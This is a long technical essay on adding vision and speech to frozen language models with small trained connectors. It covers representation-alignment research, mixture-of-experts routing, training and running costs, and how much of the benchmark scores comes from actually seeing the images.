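When the team also trained the CLIP encoder and inserts in the language model, the caption score fell to 47.5 and the question score rose only slightly, to 41.5%. So training one matrix worked about as well as a much more invasive method. The question scores are less impressive, because GPT-J scored 37.0% without a picture and did worse with BEIT's vectors.

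CLIP's result is weak evidence for the shared-organisation account, because captions had already shaped its vectors. BEIT is the cleaner test, and its result is mixed. With BEIT, the language model rarely named the right animal, but its wrong answers were as closely related to the right ones as they were with CLIP. BEIT's vectors seem to have conveyed something like "small, furry, lives in woods" without distinguishing a squirrel from a rabbit. After further training on image classification, BEIT's caption score rose to 51.0. Merullo and colleagues did not use the same number of vectors per picture for each encoder, but a shortage of vectors can't explain BEIT's poor results, since it supplied 196 per picture and NF-ResNet supplied two.

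### How far image and text models agree

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as image and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items more similarly. They suggested that both kinds of model are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, connecting the two should get easier with each generation of models.

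Their main measure compares neighbourhoods. Take $n$ pictures with captions. For picture $i$, find the $k$ other pictures with the closest vectors, find the $k$ captions closest to its own caption, and compute the share that match:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and $k = 10$. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with far more pairs. The average score for DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and a 3-billion-parameter language model fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car as the nearest neighbour of a car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the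 same make. Two models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. When $k$ grew in proportion to the collection, agreement between image and text models held steady, which means that they share broad categories but not fine distinctions. The paper also tested 55 language models and found that recent gains on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer brought closer agreement with the image encoder.

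Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also found, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that bigger networks can score higher by chance, because their vectors have more dimensions and there are more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. When they estimated this effect by shuffling which items were paired and corrected for it, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, though agreement about near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a collection of about a thousand items even the near neighbours are only coarsely similar. The dispute continues, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" while granting that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

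This criticism weakens the broader hypothesis more than it weakens the explanation of why a small connector can work. A connector is trained on pictures paired with answers, so it can learn a usable mapping between the encoder and the language model even if the two don't place the same items near each other. It also passes on hundreds of vectors per picture, while these studies compare only one. But if the two models share only broad categories before the connector is trained, the finer distinctions have to come from that training or from an encoder that has already learned from language.

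To test the effect of gaps in training, Gideoni and colleagues removed every example of certain everyday concepts from the paired data, after checking that the encoder and the language model each recognised those concepts separately. With a small frozen encoder and a frozen GPT-2, the combined model named the missing concepts in 1.2% of test pictures, compared with 84.0% after training on the full data. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, the figures were 21.5% and 87.3%, even though LoRA inserts had let its backbone adapt too. Without the removed examples, the LLaVA model described a pizza as a round pie with a crust and an umbrella as a kite, but it correctly identified a toothbrush.

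That seems to conflict with Baseten's graft, which sometimes named Stephen Hawking although his name was not in its training data. The encoders may explain the difference. Gideoni and colleagues deliberately used encoders trained only to classify images, whereas Baseten's came from Kimi K2.6, which already handled images and text together. A connector for an encoder like Baseten's probably has less to learn and is more likely to carry over concepts missing from its training data. Nobody has yet repeated the missing-concept experiment with that kind of encoder.

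### What image vectors look like inside the backbone

Looking up the nearest word in the backbone's input vocabulary is the obvious way to interpret a converted image vector, but it doesn't work very well. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested it on nine combinations of frozen encoder and frozen language model, for which they trained connectors, and on six published models that read images. Across all fifteen, the nearest word made sense for only 32% of image vectors.

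The team then compared the image vectors with those the backbone computes for words within sentences, using about 3 million captions. This time 68% had a sensible match. For example, a patch of a tall building matched "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories. (GPT-5 judged the matches, and its judgments agreed substantially with human ones on 1,020 cases.) Even at the backbone's input, the image vectors mostly resembled text vectors from well inside it, often from layer 8 or 16. The input embedding of "stories" is the same for floors and for tales, and the backbone needs several layers to distinguish the two using the surrounding words. The connector appears to skip that step and produce vectors that are already close to the specific meaning. A purely linear connector gave much the same result.

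Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They joined CLIP to a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a linear connector, then used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's state into recognisable features. The image vectors matched the backbone's text features only from about layer 18 of 26. But Venhoff and colleagues compared each image vector with text features from the same layer, while Krojer and colleagues accepted a match from any layer. An image vector that already resembles mid-layer text when it enters the backbone would therefore match in the early layers by Krojer's test but not by Venhoff's. Krojer and colleagues also found that image vectors change very little between layers, so the early layers may carry them mostly unchanged to layers that can use them.

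Interpretable vectors are not always adequate for captioning. DINOv2's vectors had sensible matches about as often as those from encoders trained with captions, but its grafts averaged 4.4 out of 10 for caption quality, compared with 6.8 for the others.

### Detail that never reaches the backbone

Write $e$ for the encoder and $c$ for the connector. If the encoder gives two pictures $x$ and $x'$ the same vectors, then

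$$e(x) = e(x') \quad \Rightarrow \quad c(e(x)) = c(e(x'))$$

for every possible connector, and no backbone can tell the pictures apart. Real encoders rarely produce exact ties, but they can make a difference so faint that the connector never learns to convey it. Merullo and colleagues checked whether this had happened with BEIT by training simple classifiers directly on the encoders' vectors, with no language model involved. BEIT's vectors still separated fine categories less well than the other two encoders' did, so at least part of the missing detail was missing before the connector.

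The connector can blur details too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output in three published models. Patches that were hard to reconstruct predicted wrong answers. In one photograph, LLaVA misread the fifth in a row of numbers, and several patches showing the answer were among the worst reconstructed. The team also measured how many of a picture's nearest neighbours changed between the encoder's output and the connector's, but this is harder to interpret because a connector can evidently rearrange the vectors for the better. About half changed in LLaVA and Idefics2. Nearly 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL, yet in searches for pictures of the same bird species, the first result was correct 10.7% of the time with the connector's vectors and 4.2% with the encoder's.

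Most mistakes may instead happen because the model fails to use visual evidence it has encoded. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for evidence of an object and of its colour, material or shape. They estimate that the model had encoded the relevant evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These are simple attributes of visible objects, so the share could be quite different for small print or medical scans, where the encoder is more likely to lose relevant detail.

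A strong language model can make up for some weaknesses in the vision encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) partly disabled the step in which CLIP's patches exchange information, and found that the language model could largely recover the lost performance. It did so by combining the patches itself, which works only if some patch still contains the information. A better language model will therefore help with relations between parts of a picture, but not with a digit too blurred for the encoder to read.

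### When a higher-ranked encoder does worse

The encoder that leads published comparisons can be the worse choice for a small connector. In September 2026, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues tested two sound encoders in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*. A connector with 16.4 million parameters converted each recording into 64 vectors for a frozen 2-billion-parameter model that turns text and images into vectors for search. The team was already using the Whisper-type encoder from the multimodal model Qwen2.5-Omni. They tried the sound encoder Dasheng because it had scored 55.8 for finding recordings from a description in an earlier comparison, against 46.5 for the speech encoder Whisper-Base. That comparison put only a shallow layer on top of each encoder. When Tonmoy and colleagues trained with the same 45,000 recordings, 800 steps and type of connector for both encoders, Dasheng scored 16 points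 lower than the Qwen2.5-Omni encoder.

With Dasheng, the correct description was among the first ten results for 46.9% of recordings, compared with 63.1% with the Qwen encoder. When descriptions were used to search for recordings, the figures were 53.8% with Dasheng and 68.4% with Qwen.

The team acknowledges that encoder size is a large confounder in this comparison, since Dasheng has 86 million parameters and the Qwen encoder has about 640 million. The Qwen encoder had also been trained to provide input to a language model from the same family as the backbone. In the earlier ranking, Dasheng had beaten Whisper-Base, a much smaller relative of the Qwen encoder. The result shows that a ranking from one set-up can mislead a builder who works with another, but not that Dasheng is worse for its size. The system tested here was also a search system, which is one step further from a chat model.

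Tonmoy and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is in the backbone's layers, which had never processed sound, rather than in the encoder. They added small trainable inserts to every layer, active only when the input contains audio, and gained 3.4 to 5.4 points, which supports part of their conclusion. But swapping the encoder had changed the result by 16 points, so encoder choice clearly still matters. The important factor seems to be how well the encoder suits a language model, and the surest way to test this is to train a connector for each candidate encoder on the actual backbone.

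### The dispute over mixture-of-experts backbones

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that run all their parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model such as GLM-5.2, a router in each layer chooses the sub-networks, or experts, for each position. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) gives the standard form. From the current state $x_t$ at position $t$, the router computes

$$s_t = W_r x_t + b_r,$$

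one score per expert, and only the $k$ highest-scoring experts run. One of the models in that paper uses 8 of 128. Developers of text-only models train $W_r$ on text alone, so an image vector could in principle end up with experts that can do nothing useful with it.

In *GPT-OSS-20B-Vision*, independent developer Vincent Kaufmann describes trying to add vision to gpt-oss-20b, a text-only open-weight model from OpenAI. He worked alone with one DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. A full run that trained only the connector produced "pure garbage". He believes the model's routers misdirected the image vectors, which they had not encountered in training.

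The version that worked also changed the backbone. According to Kaufmann's model card, *GPT-OSS-20B-Vision Preview (Proof of Concept)*, the encoder is SigLIP, which cuts a 384 × 384-pixel picture into 729 patches. Most grafts use only an encoder's last layer, but Kaufmann joins each patch's vectors from layers 9, 18 and 27 end to end, so the connector receives edges and textures from the early layers as well as more abstract features from the later ones. This gives 3 × 1,152 = 3,456 numbers per patch, which a two-layer connector with 18.2 million parameters converts to the 2,880 that gpt-oss takes. LoRA inserts adapt the backbone, which is compressed to four bits per parameter. After 9,000 of a planned 40,461 steps, the model could describe scenes in coherent sentences, though it invented details.

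This doesn't establish that routing was at fault. The card lists inserts in the backbone's attention and feed-forward parts but not in its routers. These inserts change what the routers receive, but they also change everything else the backbone computes, so they could have fixed almost any problem. Kaufmann published no measurements of which experts the image vectors reached.

*gpt-oss-vl-exp* is a direct counterexample on the same backbone. It joins a newer SigLIP to gpt-oss-20b with a connector of 16.5 million parameters. Training only the connector at first cut the loss from 7.52 to 1.13 in 1,250 steps, and the frozen model reasoned about a parallelogram using point labels that appeared only in the picture. A second stage added LoRA inserts to the attention layers and improved the descriptions, though accuracy on a 24-question test stayed at about 40%. With the inserts switched off, the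 model hallucinated about a map and repeated itself. The connector may have adapted to the inserts during the second stage, as Iskandar and colleagues observed in their own experiments, so this failure may not support Kaufmann's view.

Training only a connector has also worked on larger models. autotrust's *vision-gpt-oss-120b* keeps the bigger gpt-oss model frozen, trains only a connector and answers questions about charts and documents. Baseten's connector-only graft onto GLM-5.2 worked too. Image vectors may well be routed unevenly across the experts, which isn't a failure in itself. *Long-Tailed Distribution-Aware Router For Mixture-of-Experts in Large Vision-Language Model* (2025) says that image tokens are distributed far less evenly than text tokens, and its method stops forcing them to spread out across the experts.

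DeepSeek V4 Flash has a routing problem of a more definite kind. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the first several layers use hash routing, in which a fixed function picks the experts from the token's number in the vocabulary:

$$\text{experts}(t) = h(\mathrm{ID}_t).$$

The vector's content does not affect the choice of experts. An image vector has no vocabulary number, and if every image position used the number of a single placeholder token, those layers would send them all to the same few experts.

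The graft by a480, made for the browser-agent project WebBrain, gives image positions invented token numbers from a fixed list of 64 that repeats along the sequence. The first image vector and the sixty-fifth therefore get the same experts, whatever they show. Text tokens keep their real numbers and their usual experts. a480 trained only the connector's 40,119,040 parameters, on 100,000 examples. Training needed a 16-bit reconstruction of the backbone, because the software for the compressed release can't calculate how a change in the input would alter the output. The graft has passed two live image tests on the compressed backbone, which shows that it runs but is little evidence of how well it reads images. It is unknown whether 64 numbers work better than one, or than numbers chosen by content.

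Hash routing can't explain Kaufmann's failure, because the routers in gpt-oss use the vector's content. A fault in the recipe seems more likely to me than a general barrier, so the evidence doesn't justify calling mixture-of-experts models unsuitable for connector-only training.

Several differences between the two gpt-oss-20b grafts could account for the result. Kaufmann's sample code places the image vectors before a bare instruction, without the conversation format on which OpenAI trained gpt-oss, while *gpt-oss-vl-exp* inserts them into a properly formatted conversation. If the failed run also left out the format, incoherent text would be expected, and LoRA training could have fixed the problem by teaching the backbone to work without the format. Kaufmann's connector also has no normalisation step, although it combines vectors from three depths of the encoder whose values may differ greatly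 in size. The loss can also plateau for a long time before it drops, as Lee and colleagues saw on all four of their Qwen3 models.

To test whether misrouting made Kaufmann's connector fail, a tester could record which experts each image vector reaches, then force the same vectors through other sets of experts. This would isolate the effect of routing because, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* notes, once a model's weights are fixed, its loss at a given position depends on the route alone. Misrouting would be a cause if some of those other routes made the correct answers much more probable; otherwise, the fault would more likely lie in the vectors or the prompt.

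A second check would compare two training runs. The first would train the connector and the routers and leave the rest of the backbone frozen. The second would train the connector with LoRA inserts but lock every image position to the experts it reached in the earlier failed run. If Kaufmann's account is right, the first run should succeed and the second should fail. Using the same recipe on a model without experts would show whether the recipe works at all. All of *gpt-oss-vl-exp*, including its failed launches, took about seven processor-hours, so one person could run the whole comparison.

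## What image grafts cost and how well they see

*gpt-oss-vl-exp* took seven processor-hours on a rented Nvidia A100, which cost its developer about $20, or just under $3 an hour. An AI coding agent wrote all the code for another 40 cents. The developer puts the total for the weekend at about $20.50, including six attempts to prepare the data and four training runs that failed at launch.

Few other builders have published what they spent. Daily News' *Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision via a 40M-Parameter Connector*, a page on a news-summary site, puts the cost of a480's graft at around $2,000. The developer's own model card gives no price, so the figure is unconfirmed, but it is plausible. At 16 bits per parameter, the 284-billion-parameter backbone needs 568 gigabytes, slightly more than four H200s hold, so a480 probably rented a machine with eight. At an assumed $3.50 per hour for each H200,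 $2,000 would pay for about three days of its use.

Kaufmann trained on a desktop machine for three and a half days, so he paid nothing to rent hardware. He estimates that about $3,000 of processor time would bring vision on both gpt-oss models to production quality, but he made that estimate while asking for sponsors, and nobody has tested it.

*GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)* (2026) describes a sister project of *fable-glm-vision* that tries to teach GLM-5.2 to click on the right part of a screen. Each training step took about 57 seconds on four H100s, so the latest 1,000 steps took about 63 processor-hours and cost about $220 at the same assumed rate.

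In the table below, a dash marks a figure that the developer's description doesn't give. The connector sizes for autotrust's graft and *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* are calculated from the published layer widths. For example, autotrust's connector has 5,376 × 8,192 + 8,192 × 2,880, or about 68 million, parameters.

| Graft | Backbone | Trained parameters | Examples | Training hardware | Reported price | Score | Known failures |
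|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *gpt-oss-vl-exp* | gpt-oss-20b | 16.5M connector, 8M LoRA | – | A100, about 7 processor-hours | $20.50 | About 40% on 24 questions | Colours, fine detail |
| Kaufmann | gpt-oss-20b | 18.2M connector, plus LoRA | – | One DGX Spark, 3.5 days | – | – | Small text, counting, spatial relations |
| autotrust | gpt-oss-120b | About 68M | – | – | – | 43.7% on MMMU | – |
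| Baseten, July version | GLM-5.2 | 49.5M | 66,000 images, then reinforcement learning | – | – | 55% on MMMU-Pro | – |
| *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* | GLM-5.2 | About 94M | – | – | – | 52.0% on MMMU | Pointing, stylised pictures |
| *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)* | GLM-5.2, cut down | 44.8M | 116,241 | Four H100s | – | 4.3% of clicks near the target | Pointing |
| a480 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.1M | 100,000 | H200s | $2,000, unconfirmed | Two live image tests passed | Small text, small controls, pointing, invented details |
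| umans-ai | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | – | – | – | – | 54.56% on MMMU | Small text, pointing |

Developing a method for image grafts costs more than reusing a published one. The roughly 5,860 processor-hours that Lee and colleagues reported would cost about $20,000 at $3.50 an hour. Later builders got most of the benefit without paying for the research. Both a480 and the developer of *fable-glm-vision* credit Baseten's published method.

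### What others had already paid for

These prices cover only the last and smallest part of the work. Training a network with $N$ active parameters on $T$ tokens takes roughly $6NT$ operations: about $2NT$ for the forward pass, $2NT$ to carry the error signal back through the layers, and $2NT$ to calculate the weight changes. A builder who freezes the backbone skips the weight-change calculation and needs about $4NT$.

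DeepSeek trained V4 Flash on 32 trillion tokens, according to SiliconANGLE, and the model uses 13 billion parameters at a time. a480's 100,000 examples had at most 2,048 tokens each, or about 205 million tokens in total. If the training made one pass through them, the ratio is

$$\frac{6 \times (13 \times 10^9) \times (3.2 \times 10^{13})}{4 \times (13 \times 10^9) \times (2.05 \times 10^8)} \approx 234{,}000.$$

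DeepSeek's training run took over 200,000 times as much arithmetic as the graft, not counting the company's later training stages or the work of its research staff. Moonshot AI and Google had also paid to develop the image encoder. A graft costs $20 or $2,000 only because other companies spent far more and then released the resulting models for free.

Some of the builder's costs should keep falling. Processor time gets cheaper over the long run as chips improve, although shortages can push rental prices up for a while. Labour costs have fallen faster, since a coding agent can now do for 40 cents work that used to require an engineer who knew the field. The backbone is free to the builder, whatever its developer spent, so a better one lowers the cost of reaching a given level of ability. But better backbones also tend to be bigger, which raises the memory needed to train a connector and to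 run the finished model.

### Running the result

For the large models, running a graft soon costs more than training it. Baseten's main build of GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, which cost about $20,000 a month at $3.50 an hour each. The uncompressed *GLM-5.2-VL* needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, or sixteen H200s. Its developers also offer a compressed edition of about 417 gigabytes, but it produces about 2 tokens a second instead of 80.

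Other people have reduced these requirements further. *GLM-5.2-TR3-Vision* combines Baseten's vision components with a copy of GLM-5.2 compressed to three bits per parameter, and runs on four workstation graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory each. A user of Nvidia's developer forum got Baseten's graft working on four DGX Spark desktop machines after removing some of the backbone's sub-networks, but had tried it only on simple text reading and classification. Compressing the backbone or removing parts of it might harm vision more than it harms text, and neither project has published an image score that would show whether it does.

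The gpt-oss-20b graft's developer, by contrast, ran it on a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many people who play computer games already own. So the grafts that almost anyone can run are currently also the weakest.

### How much of the score comes from looking

Three of the grafts in the table scored 43.7%, 52.0% and 54.56% on MMMU, the original version of MMMU-Pro. These scores are less impressive than they look, because many of the questions don't require the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models only the text of the MMMU questions, eight times each, and the models averaged 51.2%. A model can sometimes answer without the image because only one of the options makes sense or because it learned the fact in training.

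So *GLM-5.2-VL* and umans-ai's graft score about as well as models given no images, and autotrust's graft scores worse. None of the three developers has published a score for the same system with the images withheld. Without that score, readers can't tell whether the connector added 20 points to a weak starting score or almost nothing to a strong one. The five models in Yuan and colleagues' test were different from these backbones, so 51.2% is only a rough guide. A poor connector could also reduce a score, if its vectors lead the backbone to wrong answers or stop it from reasoning.

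The *GLM-5.2-VL* results by subject fit the idea that the graft relies heavily on knowledge to answer questions. It answered 70.8% of questions correctly in the humanities and social sciences, but only 46.2% in engineering and 43.3% in business, where questions often depend on the numbers in a table or the labels in a diagram. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the subjects also differ in difficulty.

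Other tests have the same problem. On *VMMU* (2025), a set of Vietnamese exam questions, commercial models averaged 51.47% without the visual material, which was 21.27 points lower than with it but about twice the 25.92% expected from guessing. On *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 57% and 94% with images and between 49% and 60% without them.

Baseten's later graft is the exception, because Lee and colleagues measured it both ways on the harder MMMU-Pro. A simple way to use such a pair of scores is to ask what share of the questions missed without the image the model gains, on balance, by seeing it:

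$$g = \frac{s_{\text{image}} - s_{\text{blind}}}{100 - s_{\text{blind}}}.$$

GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% with images and 42.3% without, which gives a $g$ of 25%. GLM-5.3 scored 62.9% and 41.9%, which gives 36%. The newer backbone did no better without images, so its whole advantage came from using the images better. This is good evidence that the graft provides useful visual information and that a better backbone makes more use of it. GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model in the *HumanVQA* comparison, went from 54.3% without images to 88.4% with them, a $g$ of 75%, but on easier questions.

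The scores are also uncertain because the samples are small. If *gpt-oss-vl-exp* got 10 of its 24 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 61%. Even with MMMU's 900 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the gap between 52.0% and 54.56% may be due to chance. The developers also used different reasoning settings. And autotrust calls its result uncontaminated because the connector's training data contained no MMMU questions, but gpt-oss-120b itself may have been trained on some of them.

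### Compared with natively multimodal models

A natively multimodal model is one its own developer trained to take several kinds of input. The best open-weight ones score well above the grafts. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 81.6% on MMMU-Pro without tools. That is almost 25 points above Baseten's graft on GLM-5.2 and 19 above the one on GLM-5.3.

Small models are the more informative comparison because they cost much less to run. umans-ai lists two for context. Its graft, which has a backbone of 284 billion parameters, scores two points higher on MMMU than Pixtral 12B and four points lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an earlier-generation model about one-fortieth the size.

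Matching Claude 4.5 Haiku, as Baseten claims to do, means roughly matching a free model that runs on a laptop, at least on questions like those in MMMU and MMMU-Pro. Yuan and colleagues built a stricter test by removing questions that models could answer without seeing the image, questions that nearly every model got right, and questions with faulty answers. Only 15.7% of MMMU remained. On the remaining questions from 18 tests, Haiku averaged 30.9%, while Qwen3.5-4B, the laptop model, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged 42.0%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Haiku, because it was one of the five models whose text-only answers were used to decide which questions to remove. On the questions from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, the two were level, at 31.6% and 31.9%.

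The grafts can still be useful. A 4-billion-parameter model can't write software or follow a long argument as well as GLM-5.2 can, and a person may need one system that can do those things and also interpret images. Given the grafts' weak scores, though, their answers about pictures deserve less trust than the quality of their prose suggests.

### Small text, counting and pointing

The developers' lists of failures overlap a good deal, and small text comes up most often. For some grafts, the cause is a limit on image resolution. a480 trained with at most 512 merged vectors per picture, each covering 28 by 28 pixels, or about 400,000 pixels in total. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot has over 2 million, and shrinking it to fit reduces letters 14 pixels high to about 6 pixels. Baseten's limit of 4,096 vectors fits the same screenshot at full size, but the image then takes up more than 2,600 positions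 in the prompt.

Other errors come from the training data. Depending on the settings, *gpt-oss-vl-exp* identified an orange cat as a pig or a rabbit, or described it as white. It also described an orange sunset sky as blue. Its developer attributes these errors to training on diagrams, which did not teach the connector the colours of objects.

Counting objects is hard for all vision models, so a graft's miscounts are not necessarily caused by grafting. The computer-vision company Roboflow (2026) tested 69 models in November. Qwen3.8 27B, a good small open-weight model, counted correctly in 64.9% of cases, which put it in 37th place.

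Pointing and screen control separate the grafts from native models much more clearly. *GLM-Local-Vision* tested its system on 50 screenshots, asking where to click on a scale from 0 to 999 in each direction. The system gave 46 usable answers, of which two landed within 50 units of the target, and the average miss was 564 units. Two points chosen at random in a square of that size are on average about 521 units apart, and if the targets were spread evenly, a program that always clicked the centre would miss by only about 382. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that the clicks "land in the right general region". Two close hits are slightly more than chance would give, so the system may be conveying a little information about position, but it had mostly learned the format of an answer.

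That checkpoint is unfinished and uses the same kind of cut-down backbone as *fable-glm-vision*, so it is a poor guide to what a finished graft could do. But the other developers report the same weakness. *GLM-5.2-VL* doesn't support boxes or points, and both DeepSeek grafts are unreliable at finding things in a picture.

One possible reason is that the backbone receives the grid of image vectors as a single sequence. The photograph of the dog from earlier becomes 16 columns and 14 rows of vectors, so the seventeenth vector belongs directly under the first, but nothing in the prompt marks the end of a row. The backbone has to infer the layout from traces of position in the encoder's vectors, and training on questions like "What animal is this?" does little to teach the connector to pass those traces on. Nobody has tested this explanation on a graft, though DeepSeek's newest model marks the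 ends of rows.

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports that Qwen3.8-27B completes 84.3% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, and 81.9% on a similar test with an Android phone. A builder who wants an agent to operate a screen would do far better with that model than with any graft in the table. On Nvidia's forum, one user doubted that grafted vision was ready for browser automation, and another replied that Baseten's graft worked correctly in a coding tool. The two views are compatible, because checking whether a page looks right requires much less precision than clicking on the right spot.

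### DeepSeek's own vision model

In August 2026 DeepSeek itself added vision to V4 Flash, using much the same design as the outsiders a480 and umans-ai. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp*, a guide to running the model, DeepSeek put a 32-layer image encoder and a two-layer connector, with about 0.5 billion parameters in total, in front of the existing backbone architecture. But DeepSeek continued to train the model with the vision parts in place, while a480 and umans-ai left the backbone frozen.

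Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp*, a copy of the release with DeepSeek's own model card, has these results, with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for comparison:

| Test | Input | Vision-Exp | Text-only V4 Flash 0731 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Text | 83.9 | 82.7 | 85.0 |
| NL2Repo | Text | 57.7 | 54.2 | 69.7 |
| Cybergym | Text | 75.3 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| DeepSWE | Text | 59.3 | 54.4 | 58.0 |
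| Toolathlon-Verified | Text | 75.9 | 70.3 | 76.2 |
| DSBench-Hard | Text | 63.6 | 59.6 | 71.7 |
| AutomationBench | Text | 25.7 | 25.1 | 27.2 |
| ApexBench | Text and images | 36.5 | 26.2 | 39.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Text and images | 27.3 | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| Chartography | Text and images | 64.3 | – | 65.0 |
| ZeroBench | Text and images | 35.0 | – | 34.0 |

The vision model did better than the text-only one on six of the seven text tests, by up to 5.6 points, and slightly worse on Cybergym, a test of computer security. If the backbone had been frozen, the two models' scores would have differed only by random variation. These results can't show whether vision training helped with text, because the continued training may also have included more text. DeepSeek did avoid the kind of damage that LoRA training did to Llama in Iskandar and colleagues' experiments.

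The gains on the image tests are harder to interpret. The text-only model took ApexBench and Agents' Last Exam without using the images, and still got 72% and 92% of the vision model's scores. Utomo (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp review*, notes that comparing the two models partly measures just the ability to see. The vision model's closeness to Opus 4.8 is better evidence. It trails Opus by 2.9 points on ApexBench and 0.7 on Chartography, and leads slightly on the other two tests.

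This model and the grafts share no test on which to rank them. umans-ai reports an MMMU score, but DeepSeek's model card doesn't. The vision model scores 83.5% on OCRBench, a set of 1,000 questions about text in images, which shows a competence with documents that neither graft's developer claims. It reads forms and business documents best and handwriting worst, scoring 58.0% on handwritten words and 49.0% on handwritten mathematics.

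DeepSeek's model shares one weakness with a480's graft. It uses at most 387 prompt positions per image and shrinks every picture to about as many pixels as an 800 × 800 square. By Utomo's calculation, 14-pixel text on a 1920 × 1080 screenshot becomes 7.8 pixels high. Users can work around this by having the model crop the part it needs and look again. The problem evidently comes from the choice of resolution, so continued training alone doesn't remove it.

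Utomo also collected users' informal tests, which show that a couple of successes prove little. After one user reported that the model had misread a clock, another run of ten attempts on the same picture produced nine correct answers. When all the hands were drawn in black, the model got the time wrong again, so it had probably been relying on their colours. Another user showed it twelve landmarks, each with a claimed name, and asked whether the name was right. It answered six correctly, the average expected from guessing, and wrongly confirmed that a photograph of Wells Cathedral showed the west front of Salisbury.

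DeepSeek soon improved on its experimental model. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* describes a successor from 9 September that allows up to 1,024 positions per image and adjusts its routing separately for image tokens, so that images and text don't compete for the same experts. The successor is much larger and needs about 614 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 202 for Vision-Exp. Someone with four B200s and a copy of V4 Flash can run either a480's graft or DeepSeek's own version, and has little reason to choose the graft unless the text side has to stay exactly the same.

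## Speech, sensor and scientific data

Vision added to an existing language model still falls well short of what the model's own developer can achieve by training it on images. Speech is easier to add, because a language model usually needs only the words, which it handles best. Satellite radar, wrist movements and proteins have no transcript, and attempts to add them have had much more mixed results.

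### Speech

Fixie AI's Ultravox is the most mature example. According to *Model Card for Ultravox*, version 0.7 joins GLM 4.6, an older Z.ai model, to the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech-recognition model. Training uses the distillation described earlier to adjust the connector and the Whisper encoder, so that the frozen GLM 4.6 responds to speech as it would to the transcript. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the replies used in training, but the training target is GLM 4.6's own probabilities.

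On Big Bench Audio, a set of reasoning problems read aloud, this version scores 97.0 with reasoning switched on and 91.8 without. The model card compares this with 82.8 for gpt4o-audio, a weak baseline by now. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its audio version had already fallen behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on another audio test, scoring 60.8% against Gemini's 67.4%. The Big Bench Audio score therefore shows that a language model with added audio input can beat a commercial voice model from two years ago, but not how it compares with current ones.

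Most of the improvement over earlier versions of Ultravox probably comes from the backbone, since reasoning improved far more than transcription. With Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B as backbones, the previous version scored between 83.8 and 85.5 on the same test. Its error rates in transcribing LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, were already between 2.55% and 2.88%, and version 0.7 only reduced this to 2.28%.

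The model card doesn't give a score for GLM 4.6 working from Whisper transcripts of the questions. That score might be just as high, because these problems lose little when written down. In *Ultravox*, the project's code page, Fixie AI gives speed as the main advantage of skipping the transcript and hopes that later versions will also pick up timing and emotion. The training target makes that harder, because the graft learns to give the same answer to the same words whether the speaker is calm or in tears. A builder who wants the model to notice the tears has to include them in the target. The transcript-based target should in principle carry over GLM's refusals along with its answers, but only tests can show whether it does.

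Speech grafts are cheap to repeat. An earlier version, which also kept the Whisper encoder frozen, trained in two to three hours on eight H100s, which is at most 24 processor-hours, or about $84 at the $3.50 an hour assumed earlier. To use another open-weight backbone, a builder changes a setting and retrains the connector. According to Fixie AI, an existing connector keeps working after someone fine-tunes the backbone.

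The encoder makes this easy. In *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model*, Khurdula, Singh and colleagues (2026) first tried to do without one. They fed short pieces of raw sound through a small connector into DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model that takes text and images and refines a whole block of text at once instead of writing it token by token. The output was fluent but unrelated to the recording, with about 94% of the words wrong. With a small frozen Whisper encoder, LoRA adapters in the backbone and about 219 hours of training audio, the word error rate fell to 6.6%.

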